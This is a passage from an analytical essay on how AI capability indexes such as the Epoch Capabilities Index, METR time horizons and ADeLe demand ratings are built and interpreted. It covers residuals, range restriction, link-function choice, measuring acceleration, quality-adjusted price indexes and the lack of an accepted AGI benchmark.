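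The better predictions matter most to someone choosing among current models. A company comparing two models for its banking service has little use for the large component that both share, and should look at the scores on the benchmarks closest to its own work. Zhu recommends that leaderboards keep reporting those scores separately, and that anyone who publishes a new benchmark run both tests on it. A benchmark that fails both tests adds little beyond another measure of general progress.

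## The risks of treating a line fitted through scores as general intelligence

Zhu's advice assumes that separate scores contain useful information beyond a model's general level. Someone who equates general intelligence with that level can reject this assumption and treat the remaining variation in scores as noise.

A model's benchmark scores place it at a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. When all the benchmarks correlate strongly, the models' points form a long, thin cloud, and the first principal component is the line that passes closest to them overall. Under the fitted-line notion, a model's general intelligence is its position along this line, and its distance from the line is noise. The notion is attractive because anyone can calculate the line from published scores, without a theory of the mind or an agreed definition of intelligence.

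Only part of a model's distance from the line is random error that would average out if the model took the tests repeatedly, and the rest would remain. For example, Burnham's second component, with Claude models at one end and OpenAI's at the other, is a departure from the line that recurs across several benchmarks.

The line also describes a population of systems, so it can't be fitted to the scores of one system tested alone. The ADeLe Team, researchers who propose a different way of measuring abilities, point out that factor analysis therefore can't find an ability that nearly all models of a generation share, because it explains none of the differences between them. An ability that nearly all of them lack stays hidden for the same reason. For example, every benchmark score of a modern chatbot depends on understanding written language, but if all chatbots understood it equally well, the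 line through their scores would not reflect that ability.

### Predicting a single task

Take a task whose scores correlate with the index at 0.8, and measure both in standard deviations. Then

task score = 0.8 × index + residual,

where the residual has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If model A is half a standard deviation ahead of model B on the index, its expected lead on the task is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two models also have different residuals, and the difference between two unrelated residuals has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 = 0.85. If the residuals follow a bell curve, A does better on the task with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.4 ÷ 0.85 = 0.47, which is about 68%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

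The same calculation for other leads and correlations gives the chance that the model with the higher index is better at the task:

| Correlation between index and task | Lead of 0.25 SD | Lead of 0.5 SD | Lead of 1 SD | Lead of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55% | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 68% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 77% | 93% | 99.8% |

The index is much more reliable when the user has many tasks. With ten tasks that each correlate with the index at 0.8, a model half a standard deviation ahead on the index has the higher average about 93% of the time, because unrelated residuals partly cancel out. They cancel less if the tasks resemble one another. For example, if a developer neglected images, its model will score below what the index predicts on all ten of a user's image tasks.

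Any average loses this kind of detail, including the score on a single benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. That figure implies the same chance of success on an easy problem as on a very hard one. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) adds that two systems can have equal averages even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones.

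### Comparing models that are close together

A correlation of 0.8 describes all models, from weak to strong. Buyers usually compare a few leading models, which differ much less from one another. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes the same problem in university admissions. Austrian medical schools select applicants by an entrance examination, so researchers can compare examination results with later performance only for those admitted.

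Suppose that the index values of frontier models have 30% of the full standard deviation. The index's contribution to differences in task scores then shrinks from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, but the residuals still have a standard deviation of 0.6. The new correlation is

0.24 ÷ √(0.24² + 0.6²) = 0.37.

The index accounts for 64% of the variance in task performance across all models, but 14% among frontier models. Of two models picked at random from the full population, the one with the higher index is better at the task about 80% of the time, compared with about 62% for two frontier models.

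The 30% figure is only an illustration, but the effect is hard to avoid in a table that covers many years. Epoch AI notes that current models differ on METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, despite the high correlations.

People also make the opposite mistake of concluding from a low correlation among frontier models, such as 0.37, that the index has failed. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who complained of the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance examination by how well it ranks the candidates who passed. A lead of a given size on the index still predicts as much as it did before. The correlation is lower because the leads between frontier models are smaller, while the residuals are not.

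### The top of the index and the top of a task

The model with the highest index is often not the best at a given task, even when the index correlates strongly with scores on that task. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) describes the same pattern in people. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA.

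Lewis explains this with a simplified world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. Most of the ten will be near average in conscientiousness, so a typical member's combined score is about four. Among the 500, around eleven should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which gives them a combined score of five or more. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though higher intelligence never reduces wealth in this world.

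If the index and the task again correlate at 0.8 for AI models, the leader of 20 models on the index is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the index but only 1.49 above it on the task. The best of the 20 at the task averages 1.87 above the mean on it. With 100 models, the index leader averages 2.01 on the task and the task leader 2.51, so the gap between them grows from 0.38 to 0.50. Hardy and colleagues found something similar on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where only one model in the top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

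One reader who replied to the essay ran simulations suggesting that the correlation has to exceed about 0.95 before the same individual usually comes first on both measures. Another found a proof that, unless the correlation is perfect, the chance that one individual comes first on both keeps falling as the group grows. A third pointed out that two measures can correlate negatively within a selected group. Mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, correlate positively overall but negatively within a given school, because schools tend to admit students with similar totals. Similarly, a shortlist of models with nearly equal index values will appear to trade one skill against another, even if no developer made such a trade.

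The same candidate can still lead on both measures if its advantage on the predictor is large enough to outweigh everything else. This happened in a simulation in one reply, where the predictor had an extremely wide spread. A new model far ahead of every rival on the index would probably lead on most tasks too. Lewis also accepts that the top candidate on the predictor is still the best choice when there is no other information.

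### Tasks that nobody tested

Even when the first component explains most of the variance in a battery of benchmarks, that result applies only to those benchmarks. Suppose there are two families of tasks. Tasks in the same family correlate at 0.79, as Zhu's benchmarks do on average, and tasks from different families correlate at 0.3. If all twelve benchmarks in a battery come from the first family, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance, and the scores contain no evidence of a second family. The resulting index would correlate at only 0.33 with a task from the second family.

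Researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to build and score, which favours questions with short, checkable answers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are rarely designed to capture real-world complexity. Benchmarks also cover social understanding poorly. Zhou and colleagues assembled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, but only about 300 could be used to estimate how well models reason about people's minds. They attribute this to a shortage of good benchmarks on the subject.

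Dhar and colleagues use such gaps to argue against treating any fitted quantity as intelligence. They would measure generality directly, as a model's expected performance over a whole environment of tasks, without assuming a hidden quantity behind the scores. They also plot several models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles against their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and find that a model with a higher puzzle score doesn't always have a higher rating. The plots are weak evidence, because any two imperfectly correlated tests give conflicting results for some models. Expected performance also depends on how much weight each task gets, so their proposal still requires someone to decide how much office work, poetry and chemistry the environment contains.

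### Training for the index

A company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest index gets a model well above average on its customers' tasks if performance on those tasks correlates with the index at 0.8. Training the model on problems like those in the benchmarks is riskier, because it can raise the index without improving the model's performance on anything else.

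Suppose a model's index is the sum of its general ability and its preparation for the benchmarks, and the two are unrelated. An outside task correlates with ability at 0.8 and doesn't benefit from the preparation. If preparation adds half as much variance to the index as ability does, the index's correlation with the task falls from 0.8 to 0.8 ÷ √1.5, or about 0.65. The shared preparation also strengthens the correlations among the benchmark scores, so the first component explains more of the variance even though the index has become a worse guide to other work.

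Dhar and colleagues make the same argument with an imaginary engineer who optimises a robot for handball and badminton and finds that it fails at polo. The failure is invented, so it isn't evidence about real systems, but experiments on real models give some reason for concern. When Huan and colleagues trained a model to imitate mathematical solutions, its mathematics score rose and its coding score fell. An index based on 41 benchmarks is harder to prepare for than one based on nine, and adding new benchmarks helps until developers prepare for those too.

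### People on the same line

A line fitted through scores would be most useful if it could place people and AI models on one scale. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI tried this by adding nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts, to the data behind a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most people score nearly 100% on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The equation behind the index gives a more capable test-taker a higher expected score on every benchmark, so no single number can fit both results. To get a one-dimensional index that included people, the researchers removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, which means the comparison leaves out tests on which people do better.

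They then fitted a version with four axes, each named after the benchmarks most closely tied to it. Each test-taker has one ability per axis, and each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. The model subtracts the benchmark's difficulty from the weighted total of the abilities, then uses an S-curve to turn the result into an expected score.

| Axis | Benchmarks closest to it | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
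|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects), SWE-Bench Pro (software work) | About level with skilled generalists |
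| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other largely saturated tests | No fair comparison, because no frontier model has taken the tests closest to this axis |

With the extra axes, the answer to whether AI has overtaken experts differs between science questions and puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the best model scores 95% and experts score 81%, while skilled generalists score 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But the researchers think their science axis mostly rewards knowledge across a whole field and shows less about doing research.

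The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis. Some of that gain probably comes from the human scores, which a single axis was bound to predict badly, so the result doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe AI models alone.

The axes are also less reliable than they look in the table. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker. Repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models still ranked lower than average people on fluid intelligence and were close to passing every human group on agentic work.

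The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which seems wrong for a task that needs both, such as an experiment that requires chemical knowledge and careful planning. The researchers tried a formula in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge on an answer.

### A dangerous ability off the line

A company that buys a model for ordinary office work may not care if it is unusually good at chemistry or hacking. Someone responsible for preventing misuse cares mostly about such exceptions, and the more abilities there are, the more likely a model is to be exceptional at one of them. If 50 specialised abilities each correlate with the index at 0.8 and their residuals are unrelated, a typical model's score on the task where it most exceeds the index's prediction will be about 1.35 standard deviations of that task's scores above the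 prediction. To gain as much on that task through general progress alone, the model would have to move up 1.7 standard deviations on the index.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known candidate for such an exception. Anthropic judged its hacking ability so dangerous that it limited the model's April 2026 release to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a software flaw, for example to run an attacker's code. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

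Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was easy to miss at first because many of the benchmarks used in early comparisons were close to saturated, and some evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes that no public test of exploitation was hard enough for the model when it was released. The gap became clear with two harder tests that followed, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

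The evidence is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. No unsaturated benchmark measures the ability to find flaws. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that people had worried most about the ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software.

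A model can be ahead of the trend over time and still have the hacking scores that its general index predicts. That would have been roughly true of Mythos Preview if it had been seven months ahead at everything. *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by Ramez Naam, who placed the model on the general index and found it well above Anthropic's own trend but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. That would suggest that a good part of its lead in exploitation was specific to hacking. Ryan Greenblatt questions whether the analysis is meaningful, and how much of the jump was general remains uncertain. But the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so it could not have revealed the part specific to hacking, however large that was.

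### Publishing the line with its residuals

Defenders of capability indexes have a good reply to several of these points. Any single predictor is wrong about some individual tasks, and the line is wrong less often than most of the alternatives. In the tests by Ho and colleagues, it accounted for most of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with the most data. Publishers can also give both the summary and the details by printing each model's index next to its residuals, the differences between its actual and predicted scores. Readers could then see where two models with the same index differ, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Falcon-180B do in school mathematics.

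Epoch AI already does something close to this with its indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its review of Mythos Preview used a modified version of the method. The statistical method therefore worked well once someone had supplied the right tests.

Publishing residuals, the departures of a model's scores from the fitted line, helps users choose a model for a benchmarked task and would reveal an exceptional ability that someone had tested. Residuals can't help with untested tasks, which have no scores. They also don't reveal that a developer has prepared for every benchmark at once, since that moves the model along the line. If residuals are worth publishing because they reflect what a model can do, they are not merely noise, and the line is a useful summary of the model's abilities, not a definition of its intelligence.

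### Rating the demands of each task

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper later published in *Nature*, starts from the tasks. Its 18 rubrics each rate how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another rates how unusual the question is, because models may have memorised common ones. The last rates the question's volume, because ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one but take no more skill at arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

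In the Sally–Anne test, for example, a person must work out where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The test could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to all 16,108 questions, and the researchers checked samples of its ratings against human ones.

ADeLe defines a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, so the value doesn't depend on how other models perform. If every model could read equally well, factor analysis would find no reading factor, but ADeLe would still give each model a comprehension level. The ratings can also explain a failure. In one example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its strength in the third doesn't compensate.

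The ADeLe Team applied the rubrics to 14 benchmarks and found that the abilities they measured matched their designers' claims only loosely. For each benchmark, the team compared a list of the claimed abilities with a list of those the questions measured. The two lists had nothing in common for nine benchmarks. The best match was SciBench, a set of university science problems, for which 40% of all the listed abilities appeared in both lists. The standard is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its questions demand that ability at a range of levels.

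For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings alone. They compared this approach with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and a model that used the average of numerical codes for the words. The table gives the AUC for each type of predictor (guessing scores 0.5).

| Questions to be predicted | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word codes |
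|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had little or no advantage on familiar tasks but a clear advantage on new benchmarks, which matter more to someone using a model for something new. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models including GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUC is not the percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, the AUC for GPT-4o was 0.85.

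None of the three predictors in the table is a capability index, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a profile adds beyond a general level of capability. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predict about as well as the full set, so good predictions don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities. The profiles also show a general trend, with newer models mostly ahead of older ones. A profile depends on which scales are chosen, just as an index depends on which tasks are chosen. The first version covers only text and has no scale for navigation or for handling images.

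The method also did worse on the strongest models it tested. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 sometimes answered even those rated 5 correctly. They propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10 and above, for questions at the top of the current scales.

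## Whether the scale can show how much better one model is

People use capability indexes to rank models and to measure how far apart they are. Ranking needs only an ordinal scale, on which a higher number means a better model. Measuring distance needs an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in capability, just as going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as from 20 to 30. Anyone who claims that AI progress is speeding up or stalling is comparing one period's gain with another's, so the claim needs an interval scale.

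Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lacks. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 in the original units of Ho and colleagues, a ratio of almost 1.5. Epoch AI's public scale fixes the same two models at 150 and 130, a ratio of 1.15. Changing the zero and unit doesn't affect the ratio between two gaps, so a gap that is twice as large as another on the old scale is still twice as large on the new one.

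Critics argue that even comparisons between gaps are unreliable, because no chart of AI progress has a good vertical axis. Readers have to infer the trait the test measures from the score, and then the capability that matters from that trait. Rankings can hold even if both relationships are loose, but the distances between models are meaningful only if both are nearly exact. For example, a sprinter's time measures speed in real units, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

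### Two curves with the same ranking

A link function is the curve that converts scores into capability. The ECI uses the logistic curve, which determines how much capability each rise in score represents. Suppose a company releases four models six months apart, and they score 40%, 65%, 85% and 97% on the same benchmark. The table gives the capability gains under a logistic curve and under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, both with a slope of 1.

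| Step | Change in score | Gain under the straight line | Gain under the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 40% to 65% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| B to C | 65% to 85% | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| C to D | 85% to 97% | 0.12 | 1.74 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. But progress is slowing under the straight line, where the first step is the largest, and speeding up under the logistic curve, where the last step is the largest. We can't tell from these four scores which is right, because any rising curve can fit them.

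A large collection of benchmarks provides only a little evidence about which curve is right. When Ho and colleagues refitted their data with the clipped straight line, it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. In cross-validation, the two also predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

The choice of curve matters less for the long-run trend than for the four models above, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one, where the logistic curve is almost straight. Replacing the distances between models with ranks also hardly changes the overall trend, since models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks. But this correlation isn't evidence that the distances are right, because ranks measure progress poorly. If a company splits one large improvement into ten small releases,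 the last ranks ten places above the old model instead of one.

### A different curve for each benchmark

The ECI assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, though difficulty and steepness can vary. On any given benchmark, going from 20% to 35% must therefore take about as large a gain in capability as going from 88% to 94%. Under this assumption, overlapping scores determine the relative sizes of the gaps between models. The assumption is doubtful, since benchmarks differ in their mix of easy and hard tasks, how easily answers can be guessed, and their marking errors.

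Suppose instead that each benchmark b has its own rising curve, f, so that a model with capability C scores f(C). An analyst can then stretch the capability scale with any rising function g and change each benchmark's curve to undo the stretch:

f(g⁻¹(g(C))) = f(C).

Every version of the scale predicts the same scores, so no amount of benchmark data can show which version is correct. Only the order of the models is the same in every version. Mokken scaling, a method that makes weaker assumptions, produces only this order.

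An analyst could also make the assumptions stricter by using only questions with the same slope. In the resulting Rasch model, one unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since a given lead implies the same odds of winning at any level. Units of ability in the Rasch model have a definite meaning, but they describe only success on these questions. An AI model that scores 50% has even odds of a correct answer, twice the odds of one that scores 33%, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

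### Time horizons and the index

METR's time horizons seem to avoid the problem because they are measured in hours of a skilled person's work. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

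Progress looks much more gradual on the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Both trends can describe the same models, because METR's method uses the same S-shaped curve as the ECI:

chance of success = σ(α(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Ability in this equation is ln h, but METR's headline figure is h itself, so a steady rise in ability appears as exponential growth in the reported horizon.

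The straight line that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon gives, in their original units and with the horizon in minutes,

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

One of these units is about 24 points on the public index (ECI), so the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since refitted the index.

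How large the improvement from one Claude model to the next looks depends heavily on the choice of scale. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the two models score 150 and 155, and that five-point gain is about a fifth of the distance from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The two results are nearly consistent, because by the formula above a five-point gain should multiply the time horizon by about 2.2, and it rose by a factor of 2.5.

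Hours of human work aren't necessarily a measure of capability. The time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, and it depends on who does the work. METR's engineers did some tasks from its own code about ten times as fast as the people it hired to provide baseline times. If the engineers were that much faster on every task, using their times instead would divide every horizon by about ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. The timing data can't show whether a model with a ten-hour horizon is ten times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. The best argument for using hours is economic, since employers often pay for work by the hour.

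### Benchmarks that follow the models

Even with the right curve, a change in the tests can look like a change in progress. Designers want benchmarks that can separate both current and next-generation models, so the tests change as models improve. Many benchmarks released since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers trained reasoning models in. Adding these benchmarks gives those skills more weight in the index and can lift the new models above the earlier trend. In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, which may be a sign of this effect.

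METR's earlier task set also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter is mostly single short actions, and most of the rest are longer software tasks with many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by five percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰) on tasks with ten independent steps. Steady progress can therefore seem to accelerate when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, and METR's trend changes slope at about that point.

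If this explanation is right, the ECI and the time horizons don't independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. Both came to depend more on multi-step reasoning around the time reasoning models arrived. But the evidence is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration caused by reasoning models would look much the same.

Ho and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the median estimate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. But dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that most new benchmarks share. They also found that models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores than on the others. The difference, which they put at about a sixth of a year's progress, was not statistically significant.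 This is mild evidence against heavy tuning to particular tests, but both groups of tests could still favour the same kind of model.

### How researchers test for acceleration

To look for a change in the pace of progress, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the capabilities of the leading models. They count an acceleration as detected if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. The 1.95-fold speed-up they found in 2024 narrowly missed that threshold. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But the simulations assumed that the index's curve for turning capability into scores was correct and that benchmark difficulty rose steadily, so they did not test what happens when the curve is wrong or the kind of test changes.

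The gaps between models on the index sometimes conflict with people's impressions. Many people thought GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, yet Ho and colleagues put the later jump at about 1 unit and the earlier one at 0.6. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, and that sparse data make the estimates for early models unreliable. Without an independent interval scale, it's hard to say whether the index or the impression is wrong.

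Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. If the logarithm of the time horizon rose linearly with the ECI, both should have accelerated by the same percentage at the same time. The mismatch could come from noise or from differences between the tests.

In its later comparison of four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each and checked how well they predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the others, fit best for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no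 acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's limits of five attempts and no external tools make it unlike the tasks in recent training, and adds that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Taking the logarithm of the time horizons partly determines whether progress appears to accelerate. If time horizons double at regular intervals, their growth accelerates when measured in hours but is steady on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with values interpolated between releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

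Anthropic uses a similar test for its own models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its version of the index over time and measures acceleration as the ratio of their slopes. That version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

According to the data-visualisation site Globaia, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in the two rates but not in how much progress a point represents. If each point gained since October 2025 represented half as much progress as an earlier one, the acceleration would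 disappear.

The ratio also depends on which models the analysis includes. Adding other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR thinks this lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the leading models in 2025, but too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. METR's overall judgment, that progress is about twice as fast, also draws on other internal evidence. Outsiders can't check the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

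Forecasts already depend on the size of this speed-up. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which they build better successors themselves.

On the public index, the ECI, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 in June 2026, and Globaia's chart shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. This rise of 11.5 points in five months is about twice the pace of the straight line. Some of it may come from re-estimation, because the original GPT-4 scores 126 in Epoch AI's table and 122 in Globaia's chart.

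### Prices that depend on the distances

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) directly tests whether agreement on rankings is enough to show how much better one model is. It estimates how fast the price of AI fell at constant quality between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that tracks each existing model's price fell only about 7% a year, because most of the improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

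Zhu therefore builds a hedonic price index, which adjusts prices for quality. It relates the logarithm of a model's price to its capability and the month:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect.

β is the extra price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effects trace the price of a model of fixed capability, so

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability.

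The capability scale is calculated from benchmark scores, using an equation much like the one behind the ECI. Ten benchmarks connect the generations because both older and newer models have scores on them. For six of the ten, the relation between capability and score varied with the year the models came from. Leaked test questions could cause this, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

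When Zhu removed the six benchmarks, the ranking of models barely changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices changed much more. Zhu calculated the fall in three ways, because capability is itself an estimate and statisticians disagree on how to allow for the error in that estimate.

| Treatment of error in capability | Annual fall in log price, all ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
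|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from each model's range of plausible values (planned in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Estimates pulled towards the average for models of the same date | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates taken at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the bottom row, removing the benchmarks reduces the annual fall from 59% to 32%. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations either way. But removing the benchmarks changed the distances between models, which roughly halved β, from 1.00 to 0.48, and so roughly halved the value that the index assigns to better quality.

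The evidence is weaker under the method Zhu planned in advance, because the interval for the difference includes zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct, and the list of suspect benchmarks comes from the study's own audit. In all six versions, the central estimate has prices falling faster than the index of existing models shows. A statistical agency could therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the index's error, but much less confident about its size.

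### Decisions that need only an order

Users of capability indexes can reply that many decisions don't require knowing how much better one model is than another. A company that wants the best model within its budget needs only a ranking, preferably on its own tasks. A regulator can require extra safeguards for every model that scores above a reference model, and the rule will cover the same models if the scale is changed in any way that preserves their order.

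A ranking can also be used to estimate how far one model is behind others in time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3, which the leading models had passed by early March, so it was a little over four months behind. Across the 90% interval for its score, the lag ranges from roughly three to seven months. Stretching the scale would change the number of points between the models but not the dates. However, four months can represent more or less improvement, depending on the pace of progress at the time.

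Some comparisons between gaps also hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. If four models rank A, B, C and D from weakest to strongest, the gap from A to D is always larger than the gap from B to C because it includes that gap. Claims that progress is accelerating compare adjacent gaps, such as last year's progress and this year's, and the relative size of those gaps depends on the scale. A safety policy that takes effect when the pace of progress doubles has the same problem.

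For those questions, the best available evidence often comes from measures with their own units, such as the money a model earns, the working time it saves or the number of security breaches it causes. Each measure is narrower than general capability and is affected by more than the model. But a doubling of successful breaches matters to a bank even if no one can say how much more capable the models have become.

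## Whether an AGI benchmark is missing, disputed or impossible

A scale that only ranks models can still show whether one has passed a fixed mark. An AGI benchmark would supply such a mark, a result that most people would accept as settling whether a system has the breadth of human cognitive ability. As of December 2026, no test has that standing. Some researchers say that nobody has built the right test yet. Others say that good tests exist but people disagree about which one measures general intelligence. Some people also think that "AGI" covers several different things, which no single test could measure.

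### The case that the test is missing

The most detailed argument that an AGI benchmark is missing comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Burnell had earlier led the study that found three factors in the HELM scores. The paper argues that existing efforts cover only part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It lists ten faculties that research on people suggests are important for intelligent behaviour. The last two in the table combine several of the others.

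| Faculty | What it covers | Included in DeepMind's 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest | Yes |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Yes |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information over time | |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | |
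| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Yes |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach | Yes |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | |
| Social cognition | Understanding people and responding appropriately | Yes |

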